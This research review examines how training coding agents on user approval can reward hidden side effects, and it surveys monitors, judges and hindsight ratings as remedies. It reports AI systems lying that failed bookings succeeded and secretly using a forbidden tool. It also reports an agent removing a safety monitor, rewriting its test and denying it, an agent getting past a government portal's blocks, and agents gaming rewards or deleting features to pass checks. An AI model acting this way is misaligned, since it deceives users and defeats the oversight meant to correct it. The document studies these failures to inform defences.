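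These results fit the theory better than they fit the original claim. A reward model without the story could judge arguments only on partial information, so training favoured arguments that looked good without the story. Developers can easily supply a missing story, but it is harder to give the user of a coding agent a complete view of what the agent did, because people use an agent so that they can leave the work to it.

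The programming result is in less doubt. Chandna and colleagues found that the experiment's code had cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. They did not retrain the programming model, so they haven't shown how much of the effect would disappear if these problems were fixed. With only ten evaluators, the original rise in errors was barely distinguishable from chance. The result is still a plausible example of a model learning to pass the checks that people usually make, but the experiment needs repeating.

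*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that approval and misleading language can rise together. After a model was trained on feedback, more than 80 per cent of its responses received the top rating of five, an increase of 48 per cent. The model also produced more unverified claims, empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (using true statements to mislead) on tasks about advising shoppers in a marketplace. However, these are faults of wording, and the experiment didn't involve hidden actions.

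### A booking assistant that learned to lie

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the closest early experiment to an agent with hidden actions. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users. In each round, the model held conversations, received ratings and trained on the best- and worst-rated conversations using KTO, a method that needs no paired comparisons. The rounds continued until satisfaction stopped rising.

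In one of the four settings, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight. The assistant's booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. If the assistant mentions the error, the user tends to give a thumbs-down. Within a few rounds, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it acted as if there had been no error and asked for more details, or tried to talk the user out of the trip by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

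This case has the same structure as the honest report and the shortcut. The user penalises an honest admission of failure but can't check a false claim of success before rating it, so the model can learn to lie without anyone rewarding lying as such. Users would eventually discover the missing booking, but only after giving their rating. To address the related problem of people misjudging consequences, *RLHS* (2025) simulates the hindsight they would have later.

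Filtering the training data helped only partly. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find and remove harmful conversations. In the booking task, the model then no longer learned to lie about success, but it learned to steer users away from booking instead, which was harder to recognise as harmful. The researchers also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the setting where the model acted as a therapist.

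In the therapy setting, some simulated users approved when the model encouraged them to do something harmful, while the others approved of sensible advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users approved of harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while advising everyone else appropriately. Average ratings or a quick check of typical conversations could easily miss this. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

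A booking assistant wouldn't need to single out gullible users, because no user can see the failed tool call. Hidden evidence is a more general problem than gullibility, since it affects careful users too.

The experiment has limits. The researchers chose settings in which they expected trouble, wrote the instructions for the simulated users, and arranged for the booking tool to fail. The conversations in the main experiments lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried training over up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm. The results show that training on such ratings can teach a model to lie about a hidden failure, but not how often real users would give ratings of this kind.

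Williams and colleagues acknowledged that their study lacked real users and cited the study by Wen and colleagues, which used human evaluators, as support. A later challenge weakened that support. Carroll, who jointly led the booking study, wrote the challenge with two others. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute the evidence about how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary training with paid raters.

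### From chat models to agents

In a more recent experiment, described in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three small models as agents that answered questions by searching for information. The agents also had access to a tool that supplied the correct answers, but they were forbidden to use it. The reward depended only on whether an agent succeeded at the task, not on how it did so.

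| Model | Used the forbidden tool, before → after | Succeeded without it, before → after | Used it but presented the answer as ordinary search, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B-IT | 0.2% → 99.7% | 15.8% → 0.0% | 0.1% → 14.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.9% → 99.9% | 27.6% → 0.0% | 0.1% → 7.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% → 100.0% | 33.2% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 5.2% |

The agents went from almost never breaking the rule to almost always breaking it. Anyone judging by the answers alone would have seen a large improvement, even though the agents had stopped succeeding by permitted means. Forbidden use still reached at least 99.8 per cent even with added general training on helpfulness and safety, based on human feedback.

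Only a minority of the agents' answers disguised where the information came from (last column). A reward that doesn't depend on the trajectory can therefore make rule-breaking routine even if the agent usually doesn't lie about it. A user who read those answers carefully might have been able to object, but no such reader contributed to the reward.

Li and colleagues say deception rose to nearly 100 per cent in all their tasks, but their own figures don't support this. In a role-playing task where the agent could conceal its mistakes or real aims, the deception rate rose from 88 to 93 per cent for the Gemma model but fell from 69 to 31 per cent for the larger Qwen model. The striking result comes from the question-answering task, where the researchers had left an obvious and highly effective shortcut available to the model.

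Although this experiment doesn't involve human approval, it weakens the argument that automatic checks resolve the concern about approval. Developers increasingly reward work that passes such checks, which aren't subject to fatigue or flattery. But a check that examines only the final answer misses the same side effects as a user who looks only at the final answer.

*DecepEval* (2026) puts existing agents under pressure to report success, without retraining them, and compares their final reports with what happened during the task. In a coding task based on Tornado, a Python framework for web services, an agent understood the defect but ran only limited tests and overstated how much it had completed. Its report didn't match the files it left behind. This shows that agents can misreport their work when the recipient sees only the final message. It can't show why, since the cause could be the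 agent's instructions, the text it first learned from, or some other part of its training.

### What is known about deployed agents

None of these experiments trained an agent in commercial use on approval from real users and counted hidden side effects before and after. The booking study used simulated users, the programming study used easy tests in place of approval, and the forbidden-tool study rewarded correct answers. All of them trained models much smaller than those behind today's leading coding agents.

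There is better evidence that feedback from real users can distort a deployed model. OpenAI used a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, although it had also made other changes and the faults were visible in the answers. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has reported cases in which a model in training gamed user feedback. Neither company's experience shows how often models caused side effects that users never noticed, and ratings alone couldn't show this.

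Larger models could make the problem better or worse. A more capable agent can finish more tasks honestly, so it less often has to choose between giving a disappointing report and taking a shortcut. But it may also find shortcuts that are harder to detect, and its users may stop checking as its record improves. In the illustrative example, the detection rate that matters is the one on tasks the agent still can't finish, and that rate could fall even as the agent gets better overall.

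A direct test would give two copies of the same agent the same tasks. Raters would see only the outcomes from one copy, but both the outcomes and the trajectories from the other. After training each copy on its own ratings, the researchers would inspect new work from both for special-cased tests, weakened checks and collateral changes. If the copy rated on outcomes alone produced more of these, the raters' limited view would be the likely cause. The raters would have to be people using the agent for their own work, because paid evaluators may check more carefully, or care less about the result, than someone whose business depends on the code.

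## Whether later use exposes what approval missed

A user who misses a side effect when approving the results may discover it later. The shop's developer might learn of the rewritten refund rule only when a customer returns something, perhaps a week after the approval.

Several companies now learn from what users do after an agent delivers its work. This implicit feedback is far more plentiful than ratings because almost every user takes some further action.

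### Rewards from live use

The code-editor company Cursor builds this feedback into training. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (reinforcement learning), by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the process for Composer, Cursor's own coding model. Cursor releases a version of the model, and the editor records how people respond to it. The company turns those responses into rewards, adjusts the model, checks on benchmarks that nothing has got much worse, and releases the new version. Each cycle uses billions of tokens and takes about five hours, so users can get several new versions in a day.

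The cycle takes only five hours so that nearly all the feedback concerns the version in training. If it took weeks, the model would learn from reactions to an older version of itself, and training might strengthen a habit well past the point where it still helped.

In a live test on Composer 1.5, edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. These gains are modest, and Cursor gives neither the underlying rates nor a margin of error. Response times also fell by 10.3 per cent, which alone may have pleased users. The first two measures would also improve if the model became better at hiding its shortcuts, since a loosened test that nobody notices stays in the code and provokes no complaint.

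Cursor reports two cases in which Composer gamed its reward. The first involved tool calls, the formatted commands a model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor had been discarding every example that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to send one on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples could not count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as failures.

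In the second, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking never became a worse option than editing. Without a fix, the model would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through its own monitoring and changed the reward.

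Jackson and colleagues argue that reward gaming is a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, but harder to get away with. A model that cheats in simulation just gets a higher score. Real users are less forgiving because they want their work done, so each attempt to game the reward becomes a kind of bug report.

That argument is fair for failures users can see, such as getting a fifth question instead of the change they asked for. Even so, this behaviour did not show up as a problem in the reward, and Cursor found it by watching a company-wide statistic. A weakened check would be harder to find because it might not change any such statistic. Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. That is true, but the main difficulty is establishing whether the reward does capture what users want.

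Timing is a further limit. Composer's users currently give feedback within about an hour of an edit, but the customer with the wrong refund turns up days later. By then, Cursor could have released dozens of new versions.

Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks in the background, with users returning every few hours or less often. It predicts that feedback will become less frequent but "crisper", because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. This is plausible for task success, since it is easier to tell whether a finished checkout page works than whether one edit along the way was sensible. But feedback would probably become less informative about side effects. One verdict would cover hours of actions, most of which the user never saw, and a complaint would give little indication of which action caused the problem.

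### What users say next, and what they leave unsaid

For *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team collected 125,528 trajectories in which senior engineers at the company used a coding assistant for their daily work. The team divided them into 535,737 rounds, each consisting of one user message and the assistant's full response. It then used a language model to infer the user's verdict on a response from their next message. "No, revert it" is plainly negative. Rephrasing the same requirement suggests that the assistant misunderstood it.

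The model had to cite the user's words as evidence and label unclear cases "neutral". Excluding the opening requests, it labelled 76.6 per cent of rounds neutral, 20.0 per cent negative and 3.5 per cent positive. People mostly complain when something is wrong and otherwise move on.

Errors in carrying out the work accounted for 56.6 per cent of the complaints, and misunderstandings for 21.1 per cent. Only 6.3 per cent were about the assistant doing more than the user had asked, the category closest to a collateral change. Such complaints occurred in about one round in 80. One user wanted the previous colours back, and another told the assistant to leave the code alone while they were still discussing the approach. The figure includes only overreach that the engineers noticed, so it can't show how common overreach was.

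The Qwen team reports that 98.9 per cent of users' verdicts were reasonable. The model that judged them worked from conversations that left out the assistant's reasoning and most of the output from its tools. It could check whether a complaint fitted the conversation, but it would probably have missed a loosened test that the user had also missed.

Training then treats the response to each request as a span, a continuous stretch of text with one label. The method, Span-KTO, adapts KTO to these spans. For each positive or negative span, it compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the starting model:

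r = sum over the words of the span of [log(new probability) − log(old probability)]

If training has made the span more likely, r is positive. The method subtracts a running average z, taken over other spans, and leaves out of account any constant weights:

loss for a positive span = −σ(β(r − z))

loss for a negative span = −σ(−β(r − z))

Here σ is the S-shaped curve σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and β sets how strongly the labels count. The Qwen team got its best results with β at 0.01. If the probability of each token (roughly, each word) in a 200-token span has risen from 0.50 to 0.55, then r is 200 × log(1.1), or about 19. With β at 0.01 and z at zero, the loss for a positive span falls from −0.50 to −0.55, and the loss for a negative span rises from −0.50 to −0.45. Training lowers the loss, so it makes approved work more likely and rejected work less likely.

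On neutral spans, the model instead learns to imitate the text, with a loss of −log(probability) for each word. When a word's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.55, this loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60, so training also pushes the model towards neutral work.

The Qwen team compared Span-KTO with ordinary imitation of all the conversations, regardless of label. With Span-KTO, the share of tasks solved rose from 54.2 to 59.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified and from 14.8 to 28.1 per cent on the company's own Aone-bench. It also came first on the other three benchmarks. When the trained model failed a task, a language-model judge rated it as wasting less effort and communicating better. But the coding benchmarks mainly test whether the final code works, so the results show that complaints contain useful information about task success, but not whether the model had fewer hidden side effects.

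Developers can't just throw doubtful data away, as the team found when it tried a simpler approach, imitation with less weight on negative spans. Weighting those spans at 0.8 raised the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8 to 44.4 per cent. The score fell to 35.1 per cent at a weight of 0.5, and was 37.2 per cent at zero, which drops the spans altogether. Rejected work still contained a lot of competent coding. Dropping the neutral spans would presumably lower the score more, since they make up three quarters of the labelled rounds.

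A verifier is anything that checks whether work is right, and *The Verification Horizon* calls users the most faithful kind. Tests check only a small part of what someone wants, and a reward model reduces it to a fixed approximation that a stronger model can learn to exploit. Users know what they meant and judge the work by whether it is useful to them.

This is a good reason to trust a complaint but a much weaker reason to trust silence. A user may say nothing because the work is fine, because they haven't looked, or because the fault has yet to appear. The neutral label covers all three, as well as any remark too vague to classify. Even a user who knows exactly what they want can report only on what they have seen. For tasks graded by tests, the same team checks how the agent got the result as well as the result itself.

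Suppose the assistant in these conversations sometimes loosened a test. When an engineer noticed and objected, training would make this less likely. When nobody noticed, the span would usually count as neutral, and the model would learn to imitate it along with the sound work around it. Over many rounds, the loosened tests that remained would tend to be the ones people don't notice. The Qwen team did not look for this effect, so its size is unknown. The users in these conversations were senior engineers working on their own company's code, who probably notice more than most people.

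### Which lines survive

What people do with the code could be better evidence than what they write in the chat. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used such evidence to train a critic, a model that reads an agent's work and predicts whether it will succeed. The data came from OpenHands, the coding agent whose users gave the star ratings in PULSE. The researchers distrust ratings because they say ratings can reflect surface impressions, accidental clicks or bugs discovered later.

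One alternative is to check whether the project merged the pull request. This measure is imprecise because it gives the same label to all work linked to the request, even though several conversations may contribute to one request and the user may undo the agent's changes or add fixes before the merge. Reviewers may also leave good work unmerged because they are busy.

Wang and colleagues therefore measured code survival for each segment, meaning everything the agent does between a user's request and the point where it declares itself finished:

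code survival = lines still present in the final merged changes / lines the segment added or modified

Both counts include all the commits that the researchers could trace to the segment. If one commit contributed 40 lines, of which 30 remain, and another contributed 10, all of which remain, survival is 40 / 50, or 80 per cent. A later segment that rewrites the code lowers the earlier segment's score but does not change other people's scores.

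Such labels are scarce, as only 4 per cent of about 152,000 segments had a survival score and 6 per cent had a merge result. To make use of the rest, Wang and colleagues had another language model mark every segment for 24 features, such as too little testing, risky actions without permission, or a user asking for a change to be undone. They then trained critics with and without these features. They compared the chance that each critic scored a real success above a real failure, and the success rate when each picked the best of eight attempts at a benchmark task.

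| Critic trained on | Success scored above failure, without / with features | Best of eight solved the task, without / with features |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | 64% / 58% | 57.1% / 72.1% |
| Code survival | 65% / 69% | 63.6% / 73.8% |
| Random choice | 50% | 57.9% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise the contrast between 69 and 58 per cent, which they attribute to survival being a finer measure, specific to each piece of work and less affected by things outside the agent's control. The reasoning is sensible, but the comparison is not quite fair, because each critic predicted a different outcome and one may be easier to predict. Without the extra features, the two critics scored almost the same. The 69 per cent also comes from the version that counted only complete survival as success. A version that required half the lines to survive reached 54 per cent.

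Both critics have the same target on the benchmark, and the survival critic was also ahead there. Its lead was 6.5 percentage points without the features (about ten of the 148 tasks) and 1.7 points with them (two or three tasks).

A training experiment gives more practical evidence that people tend to keep better code. The researchers trained a coding model on 3,673 segments whose code had survived in full, and the share of SWE-bench Verified problems it solved rose from 46.6 to 50.4 per cent. Training on the same number of randomly chosen segments gave 46.2 per cent.

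Survival still can't separate the trajectories in the payment example. The two lines that special-case the test and the loosened comparison survive in full if the developer doesn't notice them, just as a genuine fix would. The formula counts only added and modified lines, so it ignores an agent's deletion of a check. The script that recalculated last month's refunds leaves no lines to count. Wang and colleagues found lower survival where users had asked for something to be removed or undone, as expected if the measure records the objections people actually made. They use survival as a training signal, not as proof that code is correct.

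### More code kept, and more vulnerabilities

High survival would be reassuring if users kept code because they had checked it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this from almost 18,000 coding sessions in more than 700 public projects. The developers had installed a tool that logs their sessions and records which lines of each commit the agent wrote.

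In the September 2026 version of the data, 59.4 per cent of the code that agents wrote reached a commit, and users deleted most of the rest. The figure was 65.4 per cent without the lines that the agent itself replaced before the commit. This measure starts earlier than the OpenHands one, which excludes anything the user discards before committing.

Survival was higher when the agent wrote at least 99 per cent of the committed code, a practice often called vibe coding. Baumann and colleagues also ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known risky patterns, on each project before and after every commit.

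| Who wrote the committed code | Agent's lines that reached a commit | New vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | – | 0.12 |
| User and agent together | 55.9% | 0.15 |
| The agent, at least 99 per cent | 65.0% | 0.47 |

Users kept the most code in the sessions where code was least safe. Baumann and colleagues say users may have kept more code because it better suited their requests or because they examined it less closely. The vulnerability figures fit the second explanation better, but they don't prove it. People may choose vibe coding for different kinds of project, and two of Semgrep's rules accounted for nearly half of the findings. One of those rules, which produced a third of the findings, concerns how automated build files refer to outside components, so part of the difference in safety may come from the kinds of file that agents wrote.

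Like any other bug in requested code, a vulnerability is not a side effect, but it too can go unnoticed until someone exploits it.

Other data on scrutiny are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code review in open-source repositories run by AI developers. Pull requests with signs of AI use were less likely than others to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it depends more on who submits the work than on reviewers relaxing when they see AI code.

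People who leave writing code to an agent still stay involved. In the SWE-chat sessions that used Claude Code, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46 per cent of prompts, however much of the code it wrote. Counting interruptions as well raises the figure to 50.2 per cent.

The Qwen team found disapproval in only 20 per cent of rounds. Its users and assistants differed from those in SWE-chat, and so did its labelling. Qwen's labeller marked unclear messages as neutral, while the SWE-chat labeller leaned towards pushback if they contained words like "undo" or "broken". A company that trains on implicit feedback also has to choose how to label unclear messages, and that choice can greatly change how much disapproval the model learns from.

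The SWE-chat figures probably make agents look better than they are. A developer who throws away everything the agent produced never commits the session log, so the worst sessions are missing. About 16 per cent of the sessions also come from a project run by the company that makes the logging tool. Survival was lower, at 44.3 per cent, in the first data release in April. Agents may have improved, but the number of projects more than tripled and the mix of agents changed, so the rise can't be attributed to better code.

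### Costs that come with the next change

Some faults surface only when somebody builds on the code. For *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents carried out each later task twice, once starting from code in which the projects' developers had made the earlier changes and once from code in which the agent had made them. The task, the agent and the hidden tests stayed the same, so the difference between the two runs measures the effect of building on the agent's code rather than the developers'.

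Across five agents and two models, agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own earlier changes. When the tests for the earlier tasks also had to pass, the gap grew to 14.0 points. Nearly all of it came from code that was already failing earlier tests when the new task began.

| Agent's inherited code | Later tasks | Solved with earlier tests passing, from developers' code | Solved with earlier tests passing, from agent's code |
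|---|---|---|---|
| Already failed earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passed earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

The 1.9 per cent partly reflects the scoring, which counts inherited failures against the later task until someone repairs them. But agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often when they started from failing code. In one project, an agent split some input into lines incorrectly. On the next task it reused that faulty logic and failed, although it solved the same task when it started from the developers' code.

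Pan and colleagues found no measurable disadvantage when the inherited code had passed the earlier tests. This counts against the idea that agent-written code is generally harder to build on, at least for other agents. It also makes weakened checks more worrying. The agents in this study couldn't see or edit the tests, so a pass was evidence that the code worked. A pass on a loosened test wouldn't give that assurance to whoever made the next change.

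The study probably overstates the harm in ordinary use, because no user stepped in between tasks. In 28 per cent of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change, which most users would notice. In another 38 per cent, the code ran but gave wrong results, which a user could more easily have approved.

Implicit feedback accounts poorly for such delayed problems. If a fault in the first task makes the third one fail, the user complains about the third. A system that labels each response by the message after it will then penalise the third response and leave the first with its neutral or positive label.

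A company could instead count how often it reverses its changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) does this for a business software company, using 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month, and by the end the company attributed about 90 per cent of them to AI. Yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

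This is decent evidence that quality did not collapse, which is all He and colleagues claim. They note that neither measure captures undiscovered defects, outages or code that is hard to maintain. Somebody has to notice a fault before they can reverse the change, and at this company the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. Automated reviews took over much of the reviewing.

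However, He and colleagues estimated that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold with AI use, compared with 1.8-fold for pull requests of all kinds. The company's records don't show whether developers were clearing a backlog of old faults or repairing new ones that AI had introduced.

### Harm to people who give no feedback

All of these measures depend on the user or their colleagues noticing a problem and caring about it. In the online shop, the wrong refunds go to customers, who never see the agent's summary and have no thumbs-down button. Most wouldn't notice an error of one cent, and those who did would complain to the shop.

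Such harm can fall far from the user, as it did in a 2026 breach in Australia. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that an OpenAI agent was looking for information about public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. It got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and viewed internal file names and figures that were not public. The portal had refused some of its requests, but the prime minister said the agent "found a way around those blocks", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that the agent also wrote files to an internal server. The portal held only aggregate data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

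The test had no end user, so no user's rating could have recorded this harm. If a member of the public had asked the same question, they would have judged the answer, and might well have given a correct spending figure a thumbs-up. They might also have kept the figure, used it in a report and never complained, so their later behaviour would have counted in the agent's favour too. Even a user who knew about the breach might have been glad of the answer, so showing them more of the agent's work would not have made their approval a measure of the harm to Medicare.

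The delay was also far longer than in any feedback loop described here. The breach happened on 18 June. OpenAI found it on 11 August, while reviewing its models' activity for misaligned behaviour, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. The government's systems had not detected it.

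## Giving the rater evidence of what the agent did

Later use reveals only the faults that somebody runs into and reports. Another option is to give the rater more evidence before asking for a verdict. Lang and colleagues tried to correct for a rater's limited view by modelling what the rater believed, but this requires knowing those beliefs. Showing the rater more of what the agent did is often easier. The rater doesn't have to be a person, since a program or another language model can read records that no user has time to read.

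### Judging the whole trajectory

Bodhwani and colleagues' model rater distinguished successes from failures much better when given the agent's actions and the task. *The Verification Horizon* describes how the Qwen team used such evidence in training. The team rewarded its coding agents for passing tests on repair tasks taken from real pull requests. As safeguards, it added a judge of the tasks and a monitor of the agents' behaviour.

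The task judge is a language model that explores the project before training starts and checks whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Some tasks referred to private conversations that no agent could read, and some tests required a spelling mistake in the output. Unfair tests matter for side effects because an agent may be able to earn the reward only through a shortcut. The judge's assessments matched people's well on unclear instructions (a best score of about 95 out of 100) but less well on mismatched tests (about 81).

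The behaviour monitor reads each trajectory, including the agent's commands, network use, file reads and edits, and final changes. It compares the trajectory with a list of suspicious patterns, mostly ways of finding an existing solution instead of working one out. A match lowers the reward. After each stretch of training, a reviewing model searches new trajectories for unfamiliar shortcuts, and the team adds the recurring ones to the list.

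| Average over three benchmarks | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests using a monitored shortcut | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed the tests without one | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests either way | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row is the sum of the two above it. The monitored model passed fewer tests overall, so a company that looked only at test results would have chosen the other model, which got about 42 per cent of its passes through shortcuts. In its introduction, the Qwen team credits the task judge and the monitor together, but only the monitor was switched on and off in this comparison.

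The 0.56 per cent figure is probably too low. The monitor that penalised shortcuts in training also counted them afterwards, so a solution that used an unlisted shortcut would count as clean.

The starting rate was also high by current standards. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports results from Gray Swan, a security company that gave agents 25 scenarios in which they could cheat. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated 4.1 per cent of the time, while several other companies' models had rates in double figures. Even at the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, an agent would have a 55 per cent probability of cheating at least once in 100 independent chances.

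A judge who read the full trajectory of the payment fix would have evidence of all its side effects, including the command that recalculated last month's refunds. A monitor that checks for a fixed list of patterns would detect less. Qwen's patterns describe ways of cheating a test, so they wouldn't cover recalculating old refunds, which doesn't help an agent pass one.

Among the behaviours the Qwen team studied before adding the monitor, the most common was fitting code too closely to the visible tests, which occurred in 30 per cent of trajectories. Those trajectories earned the reward 52 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent overall. Only 4 per cent of trajectories retrieved an existing solution, but they earned the reward 72 per cent of the time. These figures don't measure how much each shortcut helped, because agents may resort to some shortcuts mainly on tasks they are already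 failing. But the figures suggest that the most common shortcut isn't necessarily the one that training will reinforce.

Judges with access to the evidence may still fail to use it. When the Qwen team asked a language model to grade entire projects, it often read the code without running it, or wrote tests too simple to reveal much. Sometimes it repaired the code before grading it, or explained away a failing test. The team revised the grader's instructions several times and measured how often it picked the best of up to four versions of a project. That rate rose from 57.9 to 67.4 per cent, but fell to 59.6 per cent when the team added a longer list of prohibitions.

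For web pages, the team built a judge that evaluates each page in use. One model plans a series of clicks and keystrokes, a browser carries them out, and another model scores the recording and the code against a checklist. Judges given only code and still images had led models to write ever longer code, which raised their scores more than it improved the pages. The interactive judge avoided this problem. Like a person trying out the shop, it could expose the special-cased payment test only by placing a different order, and it would never see the loosened test.

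### Checking what should stay the same

An agent can satisfy a judge by removing whatever the judge complained about. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, used 25 pull requests in ten open-source projects to measure how often this happens. Each pull request added a small feature that broke at least one of the project's rules, such as a new command without the required test. Three Claude models of different sizes each tried to repair every pull request five times, for 125 runs per model.

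When the largest model was left to review the changes alone, it removed the feature in 44 runs, usually by deleting the file that contained it. The violation was gone in 80 per cent of its runs, but the model had repaired the code and kept the feature in only 45 per cent. It beat the medium model on the first measure but did slightly worse on the second.

Wynter then gave the agents findings from a commercial checker, which located each violation and described what a repair should achieve. In one version, the checker also reported when a file added by the pull request had disappeared.

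| Model | Removed the feature, working alone | With findings but no deletion check | With findings and the deletion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (small) | 13 of 125 | 19 of 125 | 7 of 125 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (medium) | 31 of 125 | 29 of 125 | 2 of 125 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (large) | 44 of 125 | 17 of 125 | 0 of 125 |

Telling the small and medium models exactly what was wrong did not reduce deletions much, if at all. The deletion check did reduce them, and the models mostly repaired the violations instead of leaving them in place. Some of the largest model's rewrites did not compile, so its benefit was small and could be due to chance.

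Wynter's company sells the checker, and the same team wrote the program that scored the repairs, so the result needs independent replication. Comparing the results with and without the deletion check is still informative because the models, tasks and instructions were the same in both cases.

The check missed an agent that emptied a file instead of deleting it. Across all the settings, it would also have missed 21 Python repairs in which the agent kept the file but deleted the new validator, the code that rejects bad data. In the online shop, it would likewise miss an agent removing the line that rejects negative totals.

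A broader check could compare the shop before and after the agent's work. Checking the tests against a stored copy of the originals would expose the loosened comparison, checking refund amounts would expose the new refund rule, and checking the database would expose the altered records. These checks would miss the special-cased test because the agent was supposed to change how the shop adds up orders. Catching it would require new tests on other orders, similar to the separate tests SWE-Gate used for reviewers' extra conditions.

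The agent must not be able to edit the stored copy. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes a case at OpenAI in which a user asked an agent to copy part of a system from a reference version without changing the user's existing tools. The agent removed a safety monitor and replaced the test that required the monitor with one that required its absence. It did not mention the monitor when it reported that it had finished, and it denied removing it when the user asked directly.

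All the tests in the edited project could have passed, because one of them now required the unsafe result. If the original test had been run from somewhere the agent couldn't reach, it should have failed. OpenAI has since instructed its automated reviewer specifically to block attempts to disable monitoring.

Sometimes something protected needs to change. If the payment test is wrong under the shop's pricing policy, a rule against editing tests would block the right repair. It is better to show the developer the edit and ask them to decide on it separately.

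Checks can also narrow an agent's attention. In one of Wynter's pull requests, a change had broken four calls to the same function, but the checker reported only one. The small model fixed only that call in four of its five runs, though it had repaired the whole fault every time without the checker.

### Asking for the rating after the consequences

People often recognise a bad outcome more easily than they predict one, so *RLHS* simulates the outcome before asking for a rating. In its main example, a shopper needs a television with a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and must ask an assistant which models have it.

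1. The shopper talks to the assistant.
2. The shopper decides whether to buy, and if so which television.
3. A separate model, called a world model, simulates what happens next, such as the shopper discovering that the television isn't 8K.
4. The shopper rates the assistant, knowing both the conversation and the outcome.
5. Training makes highly rated behaviour more likely.

In the training experiments, a language model played both the shopper and the world model. The method differs from ordinary feedback in whose prediction the rating depends on:

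immediate rating: value of the purchase, averaged over what the shopper expects after the conversation

hindsight rating: value of the purchase, averaged over what the world model predicts

An assistant can raise the immediate rating by falsely saying that a television is 8K, because the shopper then expects a better purchase. The world model prevents this by predicting the outcome without using the conversation as input. Its predictions may be wrong, but the assistant can't influence the errors through what it says. Honest advice that leads to a better choice therefore becomes a more reliable way to earn a high rating.

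*RLHS* tested the trained models with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings, and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy a product, then again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could also return the product. Buying nothing scored 0, buying an unsuitable product scored −1, and buying a suitable one scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

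| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants about the same immediately afterward, although one led them to decisions that were worse on average than buying nothing. The ratings differed only when people knew what they had bought. This is good evidence that the timing of a rating can matter, although the shoppers weren't spending their own money and the assistants gave pre-generated answers.

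These assistants only gave advice. With a coding agent, the outcome depends directly on what the agent did, so the simulation should run the changed code and ignore the agent's summary. If the simulation relied on the summary, a false report of success would produce a good simulated outcome, and the original problem would return.

In the payment example, replaying last month's orders would expose the special-cased test if the correct totals were available for comparison, and replaying returns would expose the refund rule. Neither replay would expose the loosened comparison unless it also included a later mistake that the original test would have caught. A replay would reveal the altered refund records only if it compared them with an earlier copy.

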